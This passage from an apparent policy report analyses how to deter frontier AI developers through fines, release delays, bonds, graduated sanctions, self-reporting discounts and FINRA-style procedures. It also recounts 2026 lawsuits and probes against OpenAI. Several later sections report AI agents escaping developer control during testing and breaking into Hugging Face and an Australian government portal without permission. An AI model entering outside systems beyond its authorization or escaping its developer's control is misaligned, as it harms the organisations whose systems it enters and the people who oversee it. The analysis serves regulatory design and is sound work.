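A *p* of one third is harder to reach than it sounds, because every step between the breach and the payment has to succeed. If the auditor has a 60% chance of noticing the breach, and the watchdog has an 80% chance of proving the case and a 70% chance of winning the appeal, *p* is about 34%. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) add in their survey, *law, public enforcement of*, that wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, since a company gains less from obeying if it might be fined anyway. If an honest developer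 has a 5% chance of a wrongful fine, breaking the rules raises its risk of being fined by only 29 percentage points, which is below the one third needed.

Delay weakens the deterrent, because the developer profits at launch but may not pay the fine for years. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, a $1.5 billion fine due in four years is worth about $1.02 billion today, and *p* has to exceed 49%. At 25% a year, a rate a fast-growing company might well use, the fine is worth $0.61 billion and *p* has to exceed 81%. A law could largely fix this by requiring interest from the date of the breach.

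The developer may also be unable to pay. It could take in $50 billion a year and spend $60 billion on chips and salaries. If it can pay only $0.6 billion without collapsing, a larger fine adds nothing, and *p* has to exceed 83% even with immediate payment. Putting these together, with *W* for the most the company can pay, *r* for its yearly discount rate and *t* for the delay in years, the condition becomes

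*p* × min(*F*, *W*) / (1 + *r*)*ᵗ* > *G*.

In theory, a regulator could save money by hiring half as many inspectors and doubling the fine. Becker shows that this works if offenders care only about the average penalty. But he mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are severe. He also cites data on seven serious crimes, for which the chance of conviction usually affected offending more than the severity of the punishment did. Those data may not apply to companies, but once a fine has reached its legal cap, a regulator that relies on fines can increase deterrence only by making punishment more likely or quicker.

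### What the laws allow

Four laws let governments fine frontier developers. The table uses the European Commission's *Article 101*, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California and *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* for New York's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| Law | Maximum penalty | What counts as a violation | Rule for counting a continuing breach |
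|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intentionally or negligently breaking the relevant rules, withholding or misstating requested information, ignoring a measure the Commission requested, or refusing access for an evaluation | None, but the amount must reflect the breach's nature, gravity and duration |
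| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking the company's own safety framework | None |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four failures as in California | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | The same four failures, plus failing to have the yearly audit | None, except $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement |

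The hypothetical developer takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. A single fine of that size can't deter any breach worth more than $1 million, even if punishment is certain and immediate. For fines to outweigh a gain of $500 million, a California court would have to find more than 500 violations and impose the maximum for each, while a court in New York or Illinois would have to do the same for at least 168.

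It therefore matters a great deal whether a 100-day breach counts as one violation or 100, and the penalty sections of the three state laws don't settle this. Illinois has a daily rate only for its disclosure statement, a form that lists a developer's owners, offices and contacts. A developer that failed to file it for a year would owe $1,000 a day, or $365,000. The Act also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without a current statement. Enforcing that ban would hurt a developer far more than the daily fine, but the section lists only financial penalties for ignoring it.

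Small fines make more sense for missing paperwork. Anyone can see that a company hasn't published a report, so *p* is close to 1, and writing the report costs much less than $1 million. The audit requirement in Illinois is a borderline case. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so a developer that skipped one could save as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. It would still face bad publicity and a larger fine if it did so again. The fines deter developers least from breaking their own frameworks by skipping safety tests, because they could gain the most from doing that.

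Lawmakers considered larger amounts. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and California cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois then followed New York's structure. Lawyers disagree about how large the resulting penalties are. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls California's $1 million "a high ceiling", while the New York Law Journal (2025) calls the stakes in New York "modest". At the signing of the Illinois law, Attorney General Kwame Raoul said that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming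 to Illinois*. Even the original $10 million would be less than two hours' revenue for the hypothetical developer.

The fines also look small beside the disasters the laws are meant to prevent. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage, and AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) shows the same thresholds in California's law. A $1 million fine is a thousandth of $1 billion. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the fines are for failing to follow procedures, and the Illinois Act leaves other legal remedies in place, so victims of a disaster could still sue under ordinary liability law.

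All three state laws apply these fines only to large developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Illinois also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but the section on fines doesn't cover them.

The EU's cap grows with the company, which makes it much more useful against a large developer, but it is based on the previous year's turnover. If a developer's turnover grew from $10 billion to $50 billion in a year, the cap would be $300 million, while an early launch might be worth several times that. The European Commission must also consider any commitments a company has made under the code of practice when it sets the amount.

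### Matching the fine to the harm or to the gain

A regulator that knows how much harm a breach causes can base the fine on the harm instead. Polinsky and Shavell give the standard formula: harm divided by the probability of detection. If a breach causes $1 billion of damage and the regulator catches half of all breaches, the fine should be $2 billion, plus the cost of imposing it. The company will then break the rule only if it gains more than everyone else loses.

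This makes the fine a kind of price, which is acceptable for a factory that occasionally emits too much smoke. But a watchdog presumably doesn't want a developer to buy the right to release a model that helps people make biological weapons. For rules against conduct like this, it should base the fine on the gain and set it above *G*/*p*.

Penalising a company only after it causes harm is also risky when the company couldn't pay for that harm. An accident that cost $500 billion would bankrupt the hypothetical developer, but its owners would lose no more than in a smaller accident that also bankrupted it. Polinsky and Shavell suggest penalising the dangerous act instead, such as storing chemicals in a substandard tank, whether or not the tank leaks. If skipping a safety test has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the $500 billion accident, the expected harm is $500 million. If the skipped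 test has a 50% chance of being detected, the fine would be $1 billion, which the developer might be able to pay.

Nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in 100,000, and the lower figure would reduce the fine to $10 million. The company's gain is easier to estimate because its sales forecasts and launch plans show what it expected from a three-week head start.

Sometimes the gain is too large for a fine to deter. Suppose the developer thinks that launching first would raise its chance of winning a $100 billion market by ten percentage points. The early launch would be worth $10 billion, nearly seven times the largest fine under a 3% cap. Raising the cap to 20% would only just match the gain, even if punishment were certain. A better sanction would take away the head start.

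### Sanctions other than fines

**Suspending a release** does this directly. Suppose a breach saves the developer *T* weeks, and the watchdog delays its next release by *S* weeks if it catches the breach. If the chance of being caught is *p*, the developer should expect to lose more time than it gains when *pS* > *T*, provided each week is worth about the same. With a one-third chance of being caught, skipping three weeks of tests should lead to a delay of more than nine weeks. The watchdog doesn't need to know what a week is worth in dollars. But if being first brings a lasting advantage, a later delay may not undo it, so the watchdog should try to catch the breach before launch.

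Suspensions also harm people outside the company. Becker points out that a fine mostly moves money from one party to another, while most other punishments harm the rest of society. Switching off a model that hospitals already use could do more damage than the breach did. It's usually better to hold back the next model, which nobody depends on yet. The suspension should also cover use inside the company, or the engineers could spend the nine weeks using the model to build its successor.

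Withdrawing a company's certificate can harm it as much as a suspension or hardly at all, depending on whether customers, insurers or the law require the certificate. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, while a chemical company that left Responsible Care could keep selling chemicals.

Exclusion from government contracts can cost a developer more than a large fine. If the developer earned $2 billion a year from federal work at a 25% profit margin, losing that work for three years would cost it $1.5 billion in profit, as much as the maximum fine under a 3% cap. American agencies usually bar a contractor for no more than three years. They may do this only to protect the government, not to punish the company, so they would have to argue that a developer that hid a failed safety test is an unreliable supplier.

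Penalties for executives reach the people who make the decisions. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a chief executive who wilfully certifies a false financial report can face a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. A similar rule for AI could apply to executives who sign safety reports. A $5 million fine that is too small to affect a developer could matter a lot to the executive who signs, so the rule should forbid the company from reimbursing her. Becker notes that people who could earn more outside prison generally lose more by going there. But Polinsky and Shavell would use fines as far as possible before turning to prison, because prison is expensive for everyone. The threat of prison could also drive careful people out of safety jobs, so it should apply only to deliberate deception.

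A bond paid in advance solves the problems of delay and inability to pay. A developer might deposit $2 billion with a third party before training or releasing a model, and lose some or all of it if it broke the rules. A 1977 law similarly requires American coal companies to guarantee the cost of restoring the land before they start mining. Some states accepted the largest companies' own promises to pay instead of outside guarantees. Three of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, so an AI watchdog should insist on cash or a solvent guarantor.

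Bonds cost money even for companies that behave well. If a developer pays 8% a year for capital, tying up $2 billion costs it $160 million a year. Google could afford this more easily than a new rival could. The size of the bond should therefore depend on the danger of the model and the company's record. A bond also doesn't make violations more likely to be detected.

Higher insurance premiums are the mildest of these sanctions, and the only one that doesn't require proof of a breach. An insurer that read a bad audit could raise a yearly premium from $20 million to $60 million until the developer fixed the problems. This works only on a developer that can't go without the insurance.

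### Starting small and escalating

A watchdog with many sanctions available has to decide which to use first. Polinsky and Shavell explain why it shouldn't always use the harshest. If a small spill and a large spill carry the same penalty, a company that has already decided to pollute has no reason to stop at the small one. They call the incentive to choose the less harmful act marginal deterrence. The state AI laws tie the amount of a fine to the severity of the violation, but a $1 million cap leaves little room to fine a company more for concealing a test failure than for filing a report late.

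The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found graduated sanctions in many communities that had managed shared resources successfully for generations. Her *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, mountain pastures in Switzerland and village forests in Japan. First offenders usually received small penalties. Penalties rose for repeated or serious breaches, and some of the Japanese villages could eventually banish an offender.

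Ostrom argued that most people will follow a rule if they think others are following it too. A small penalty reminds the offender of the rule and shows everyone else that cheats get caught. A heavy penalty could make a farmer who took extra water in a desperate week resent the whole system. In 2010, Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás reviewed 91 studies and found good support for most of her design principles.

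A farmer who takes too much water one night does limited damage, so the community can be lenient and see whether he does it again. But an AI developer's first serious breach might cause a disaster. Graduated sanctions still make sense for developers, but the severity of the first sanction has to depend on how dangerous the breach was.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite turned a similar idea into a strategy for regulators, which they drew as a pyramid. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. It moves back down when the company starts to cooperate.

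Ayres and Braithwaite argue that persuasion works because the regulator can escalate to severe sanctions. Companies can easily ignore a regulator that can only send letters, or one that can only close them down, since everyone knows it won't do that over a late report. For example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power to sanction nuclear operators backed up INPO's private criticism of them.

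An AI watchdog's version might look like this:

| Breach | First response | If the company repeats it or doesn't fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Filed a report three days late | Written warning and a ten-day deadline | Daily fine that doubles every week |
| Let staff use a model before its tests were finished, by mistake | Published finding and a fine larger than the gain | Delay to the next release |
| Skipped required tests to launch first | Delay several times longer than the time gained, and loss of part of the bond | Loss of certification |
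| Hid a failed test for a dangerous ability | Immediate suspension, loss of the whole bond and an investigation of the executives who signed | Loss of certification and exclusion from government contracts |

The watchdog should be able to skip the lighter sanctions when a danger is urgent. Otherwise, a company could break each rule once and expect only a warning letter. The watchdog should also count repeat breaches across the whole company, so that a developer doesn't go back to the lightest sanction with each new model.

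### Credit for reporting a fault

Heavy penalties can backfire when only the company knows about a fault. Suppose a developer discovers that it broke a rule that carries a $500 million fine. If the watchdog has a 40% chance of finding out on its own, staying silent costs the developer $200 million on average. If the fine after a voluntary report would still be $400 million, the developer does better by staying silent. The watchdog then loses the chance to fix the fault and warn other developers.

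*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) works out how large the discount for self-reporting should be. A company that cares only about the average cost will report a breach if the reduced fine is no more than the full fine multiplied by *p*, the probability of being caught, which here gives $200 million. Charging exactly that amount leaves deterrence unchanged, because the company expects to pay $200 million whether or not it reports. The watchdog saves the cost of investigating companies that have already confessed.

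By the same calculation, the state laws can make hiding an incident cheaper than reporting it. If a serious incident would reveal that a developer had broken its own safety framework, reporting it in California could bring a $1 million fine for the breach. Hiding it would be a second violation, so the developer would risk $2 million if caught. If courts imposed the maximum each time, reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of being caught were above 50%. In New York and Illinois, a second violation costs up to $3 million, which raises the total to $4 million and lowers the threshold to 25%. Courts can impose less than the maximum on a company that came forward, but the penalty sections don't guarantee this, so a company can't count on it when deciding whether to report.

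The discount can also be too generous. With a complete amnesty, a developer could skip its tests, launch early, confess and keep the profit. The US Environmental Protection Agency guards against this by dividing a penalty into a part for the seriousness of the violation and a part for what the company gained. If the company found the violation through its own audit or compliance system, reported it within 21 days and generally fixed it within 60, the agency waives the part for seriousness but can still collect the part for gain. Companies that found the violation in some other way can get 75% off the part for seriousness. Repeat offenders can't use the policy.

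An AI watchdog could copy most of this, though it should probably demand much faster reports of dangerous faults. It would also have to watch for companies that confess to a small fault to hide a larger one. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the heaviest penalties are for false reports, and companies that report nothing are the most likely to be inspected. This seems right for frontier developers too, since one that claims to have had no safety problems all year is probably not looking for them.

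The discount should end once the watchdog starts asking questions. A developer that could still claim it after an auditor requested the relevant logs would have a strong reason to wait and see whether the auditor noticed anything.

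## Imposing sanctions and making them hold

A developer facing a large fine or a delayed release will probably contest it. The watchdog needs a procedure that is fair enough to survive a court challenge but doesn't let the developer postpone the penalty until it no longer matters. FINRA, the private body that regulates American securities brokers, has had decades to work on this problem, and its rules set deadlines for many of the steps.

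### From an audit finding to a penalty

Suppose an auditor reports that a developer let its staff use a new model for nine days before finishing the tests, and suspects that an executive approved this. To find out, the watchdog needs the developer's internal messages, and the developer can most easily delay the investigation by handing them over slowly. FINRA's members must supply documents and testimony on request, and refusing is an offence in itself. If a firm ignores a request, FINRA can give it 21 days' notice of a suspension. A firm that still does nothing automatically loses its membership three months after the notice, without FINRA having to prove what it originally suspected.

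Before bringing charges, FINRA's staff usually tell the firm what they plan to allege and invite a written reply. The reply can prevent a pointless case, for instance if the executive had approved a different model. Once FINRA files a complaint, the firm has 25 days to answer, and if it doesn't, the hearing officer can treat the allegations as true. Most cases settle before a hearing. The firm typically accepts a penalty without admitting or denying the findings, which is quick but leaves outsiders unsure what happened. An AI watchdog should insist on an agreed statement of facts, because rival developers will want to know whether the company cheated or made a mistake.

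The investigators shouldn't decide the case, since they already believe the firm is guilty. At FINRA, a separate office has to approve the complaint before it goes to a panel, which is normally made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. FINRA has thousands of firms to draw on, but in frontier AI an industry panellist would almost certainly work for the accused company or one of its competitors. The watchdog could use academics, retired engineers and former judges instead. It should choose them before any case arises, so that a company can't spend months objecting to each nominee. The panel could read confidential evidence in private, so that arguments over trade secrets don't hold up the hearing.

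Meanwhile, the developer could release the model and earn most of its profit before the panel decides. FINRA can seek a temporary order against some kinds of harmful conduct, with a hearing within 15 days. An AI watchdog could similarly delay a release for two weeks, with any extension requiring the panel's approval. A short limit protects companies that turn out to be innocent, since they can't recover time lost to rivals.

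After the panel's decision, a firm has 25 days to appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council. It can then appeal to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and after that to a federal appeals court. Fines aren't due while the council and the SEC consider the case, so a firm with good lawyers can put off paying for years. An AI watchdog could require a developer to deposit the fine with a third party before it appeals.

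A firm ordered to change a practice should have to comply while it appeals. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for favouring its own shopping service. Google fought the fine until 2024, but it had to change its search results within 90 days or face daily penalties of up to 5% of its parent company's average daily turnover.

FINRA publishes its disciplinary decisions, and investors can look up a broker's record for free. A company may ask for secrecy until it has exhausted its appeals, but by then customers will have spent years relying on its old reputation. The watchdog could announce a case when it files charges and publish the panel's reasons immediately after the ruling, noting any appeal.

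Finally, someone has to check that the company has fixed the problem. Otherwise it could submit one improvement plan after another without changing how it releases models. In our example, an auditor could compare the date each of the next five models passed its tests with the date staff got access to it. If restrictions stayed in place until the auditor was satisfied, delay would hurt the company rather than the watchdog.

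FINRA rarely expels a firm, which is its harshest penalty. It imposed close to $90 million in fines in 2023, but in most recent years it has expelled fewer than ten firms, usually small ones. Its largest fine was $57 million, against the trading app Robinhood in 2021. It fined two Robinhood companies another $26 million in March 2025, and both are still in business. A watchdog with only a few large members would probably be even more reluctant to expel one.

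### Alpine Securities and the limits of private power

In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, had misused customers' money and securities and charged them unreasonable fees, including a $5,000 monthly account fee. The panel ordered Alpine's expulsion and issued a cease-and-desist order against the misconduct. Alpine appealed to the National Adjudicatory Council, which put the expulsion on hold. In April 2023 FINRA accused Alpine of violating the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and started a fast-track case to expel it immediately.

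Alpine argued in federal court that a private corporation couldn't constitutionally wield this much government power. In November 2024 the appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine through the fast-track case until the SEC had reviewed the decision or Alpine had missed its chance to request a review. An expelled broker has to stop trading at once and would probably go out of business before the SEC could hear its appeal, which would leave FINRA with the final decision on who may work in the industry.

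The ruling was narrower than Alpine wanted. The court was deciding on a temporary injunction, so it found only that Alpine was likely to win this argument, and it let FINRA's proceedings continue. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

An AI body with voluntary membership would avoid this constitutional problem, because an expelled developer could keep releasing models. But for the same reason, the developer might not care about being expelled. If Congress made membership a condition of releasing a frontier model, it should also give a government agency time to review an expulsion before it takes effect. A long hold on releases could harm a developer as much as expulsion, so it would be safer for the agency or a judge to confirm any hold within days.

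### California's suit against OpenAI

No frontier developer has yet been through a procedure like FINRA's. American officials have mostly used general laws that predate the technology. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents.

According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), his complaint alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls the testing a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the social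 value of unsafe tests.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it return money and give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls.

Bonta described the breach as "only one of 80 known incidents". According to International Business Times UK, these are cases in which OpenAI reported losing control of its agents during testing, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. If each incident counted as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be far larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations.

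AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out "over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". OpenAI also says it has published technical and independent reports on the breach and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The two sides also disagree about how much OpenAI has cooperated. Bonta subpoenaed the company around the end of September. In his complaint, he says it answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times, according to Detrow and Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software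 platform* (2026). The company also says it has found no other incident as severe as the breach. The state disagrees, citing a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for health statistics.

Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could bring out a fuller account of what happened, because each side in a lawsuit can demand evidence from the other. Myrow adds that the public might not see that account if the parties settle before trial. A settlement might still be better than waiting. Santa Clara County used the same public-nuisance theory in a case against lead paint makers that began in 2000 and did not settle until 2019, for $305 million.

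### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

On 28 September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, requested a temporary order barring OpenAI from developing any AI models without independent third-party guardrails and approval, as WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models, and the order would have prevented it from resuming without those guardrails and approval while the case continued. But Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* notes that the law Uthmeier cites allows injunctions that are "effective throughout the state", which wouldn't seem to cover training elsewhere.

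Fifteen states led by Iowa also sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it stop the kind of tests that led to the breach until it could show it could run them responsibly, according to the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The letter can't compel OpenAI to comply, but in it the states warn that they may sue.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out isn't a defence if the company broke the law. But a court order that stopped only OpenAI would give time and customers to its rivals, including any that took similar risks. A broader suit by Public Citizen and other nonprofits asks for a pause by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

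The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate the whole industry. It opened its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the breach, and in October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information. Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for the harm if their instructions to agents in security tests lead to hacks. On 1 October, Keith (2026) wrote in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

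The FTC is also expected to examine METR, a nonprofit evaluator, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. An evaluator's records could be useful evidence. But if evaluators' notes routinely ended up with prosecutors, companies would be more careful about what they let evaluators see. A law on audits should specify when officials can obtain the auditor's working papers.

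The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. It first has to obtain an order, and it can then seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook, for example, accepted an FTC order on privacy in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. The order itself can still be valuable, because these orders often last 20 years and require regular outside assessments. If the FTC won a case against a frontier developer, it could make audits compulsory for that company without a new law.

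### The European Commission's new powers

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can then request specific safeguards, or ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

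A developer can delay by disputing how much access the Commission needs, although the Commission can fine it for refusing access. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and let the developer reply before imposing a fine. The European Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can't add a penalty for each day the developer fails to comply, a power it had in the Google case.

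OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Office therefore had an incident to examine as soon as its new powers took effect. However, the breach involved experimental models, and it isn't clear how far the Act covers a model that a company has used only internally. As of 4 December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have announced a fine or a formal demand against a frontier developer under these powers.

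### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would create a power to halt models. It set out its proposals in the *Advanced AI Framework* in June (Anthropic, 2026), and by October it was showing members of Congress a draft bill based on them.

Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a disaster that would kill or badly injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relays reporting by Politico.

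Under the bill, developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and one that found an imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. To halt the model, Commerce would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other department or agency could order a suspension. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

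Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that, under the bill, the government couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bill's threshold came from California law, but agreed it was probably time to re-evaluate the threshold. His reply appears in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

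California uses those numbers to define the disasters a developer must plan for, even if none is imminent. Anthropic's draft would instead use them to decide when the government may stop a model. The draft's reported wording gives no minimum probability, so lawyers could argue over whether a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths is an imminent risk of killing more than 50 people.

The burden of proof may be a bigger obstacle. Nathan Calvin, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, says officials would have to explain in detail why nothing short of a halt would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin also thinks the bill would stop state courts from suspending a dangerous model. If he is right, a request like Florida's would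 no longer be possible.

Cimino compares the power to those officials use against urgent risks from unsafe workplaces or chemicals. Mowshowitz replies that those are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He wants the government to be able to stop a model immediately and argue about it in court afterwards. Part of his worry is that the government's only source of information from inside the company might be an evaluator that the developer chose.

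Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI is more favourable, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, especially on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He allows that someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit those powers if they didn't trust the president to use them fairly. He is more critical of the lack of licensing for auditors, which he expects would lead them to compete by offering developers the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

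Cimino defends the court's role as a protection against abuse but accepts that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He points out that the draft covers models a company uses only internally and would require developers to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems. Anthropic plans to clarify the states' role and is still considering how to stop developers from shopping for lenient evaluators.

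Cimino also says the bill wouldn't replace export controls, so the government would keep the faster and less constrained power it used against Anthropic in June. A better bill would make the court procedure quick enough for emergencies and require officials to use it.

### Who can force a developer to comply

A watchdog that can't compel a developer itself has to rely on someone who can.

| Source of power | Who must act | Why they might not |
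|---|---|---|
| Statute | A regulator or prosecutor, and often a judge | They lack staff or evidence, or politicians want to protect the company |
| Contract between members | The watchdog, then an arbitrator or court | The watchdog depends on its members for money |
| Consumer-protection law | The FTC or a state attorney general | They have to prove deception or unfairness, which can take years |
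| Insurance | Insurers | A competitor may offer the developer cover on easier terms |
| Customers | Large buyers, including governments | They rely on the model and would find it expensive to switch |
| Computing power | Cloud companies and chip makers | They would lose a major customer, and some own part of the developer |

A contract can be quick to set up, but American courts won't enforce a penalty far larger than the loss the parties could reasonably expect from a breach. Members therefore can't rely on a $2 billion fine for a late test. Suspending a certificate or publishing a finding would be easier to defend.

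Governments can also make binding agreements with individual companies. California attorney general Rob Bonta signed one with OpenAI when he cleared its restructuring in 2025 (Shopifreaks, *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). An attorney general could sue over a breach of that agreement without having to show that OpenAI had misled anyone.

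When officials use consumer-protection law to enforce safety promises, a company that says it monitors every agent takes a legal risk that it could avoid by promising nothing. If prosecutors win many of these cases, lawyers will advise developers to promise less. Regulators can avoid this by making certain promises compulsory, as California, New York and Illinois have begun to do by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

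Suppliers of computing power could act fastest. In January 2021, Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol, and Parler was offline for about a month. A frontier developer would be harder to cut off if it owned data centres or used several suppliers. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google competes with it, so either might act in its own interest when deciding whether to cut Anthropic off. Suppliers should act only on a published decision by the watchdog or a court, and their contracts should say so.

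### When a member quits

A developer in a voluntary scheme could resign as soon as it received notice of charges. FINRA guards against this by keeping the power to bring a case up to two years after a firm leaves, over anything the firm did as a member. An AI watchdog could put a similar term in its membership contract and keep the developer's deposit until any pending case is over.

The contract should also require notice, perhaps a year, during which the rules still apply. A developer that cancels its resignation and later resigns again should have to serve the full notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in 1993 and suspended it one day before the period ended, then claimed when it decided to leave in 2003 that it needed to wait only one more day.

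If the developer leaves anyway, the watchdog can publish the reason and tell customers and insurers that the developer's certificates have lapsed. The remaining members will worry about losing business to a faster rival. The contract could let them vote to relax limits on speed, but it shouldn't release them from basic safeguards.

### When the government needs the developer

A government may decide that punishing a company would do too much harm. In 2012 the bank HSBC admitted serious failures in its controls against money laundering and paid $1.9 billion, but American prosecutors didn't take it to trial. Republican staff of a congressional committee later reported that senior Justice Department officials had rejected an internal recommendation to prosecute, partly because they feared the effect on the financial system. Officials could make a similar argument against punishing an AI developer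 whose model the armed forces use every day.

The US government has sometimes been harsh with a supplier whose product it wanted. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, the administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. A federal judge blocked both measures and found them likely unlawful, according to Faegre Drinker's *National policy framework for artificial intelligence and other developments*. An administration could also respond selectively to safety violations, overlooking them at a company it favoured and using them against a company it disliked.

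An independent decision on the breach would help in both situations. The watchdog could also choose penalties that don't interrupt essential work, such as delaying the next model. If a department wanted an exemption, an official outside that department should have to approve it.

### When the developer is abroad or the weights are public

A fine may achieve little across borders. Data-protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have each fined Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company, at least €20 million. Clearview has no office in the European Union and says European law doesn't apply to it. When the Dutch authority announced its €30.5 million fine in 2024, it said Clearview hadn't changed its behaviour after earlier fines. The authority also said it was looking into whether the company's directors could be personally liable.

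The AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the Commission someone to contact, but it may still be unable to collect a fine. A membership contract with an arbitration clause could be more useful against a foreign developer willing to sign one. More than 170 countries, including China, have joined a 1958 convention under which their courts generally enforce foreign arbitration awards. Those courts are much less likely to enforce another country's regulatory fine.

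Authorities can also restrict local access. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to stop processing Italian users' data, and its app disappeared from Italian app stores. But DeepSeek had published the weights of its models, so anyone in Italy who had downloaded them could keep using the models.

Once weights are public, the watchdog can't undo the release by suspending the model. It can ask hosting sites to take down their copies, which would reduce casual use, and keep the developer's deposit to pay for defences. If a model was good at exploiting a particular kind of software flaw, for example, the money could go towards fixing that flaw in hospitals and water companies. The watchdog could also require an outside auditor to approve the developer's next model before the developer publishes the weights.
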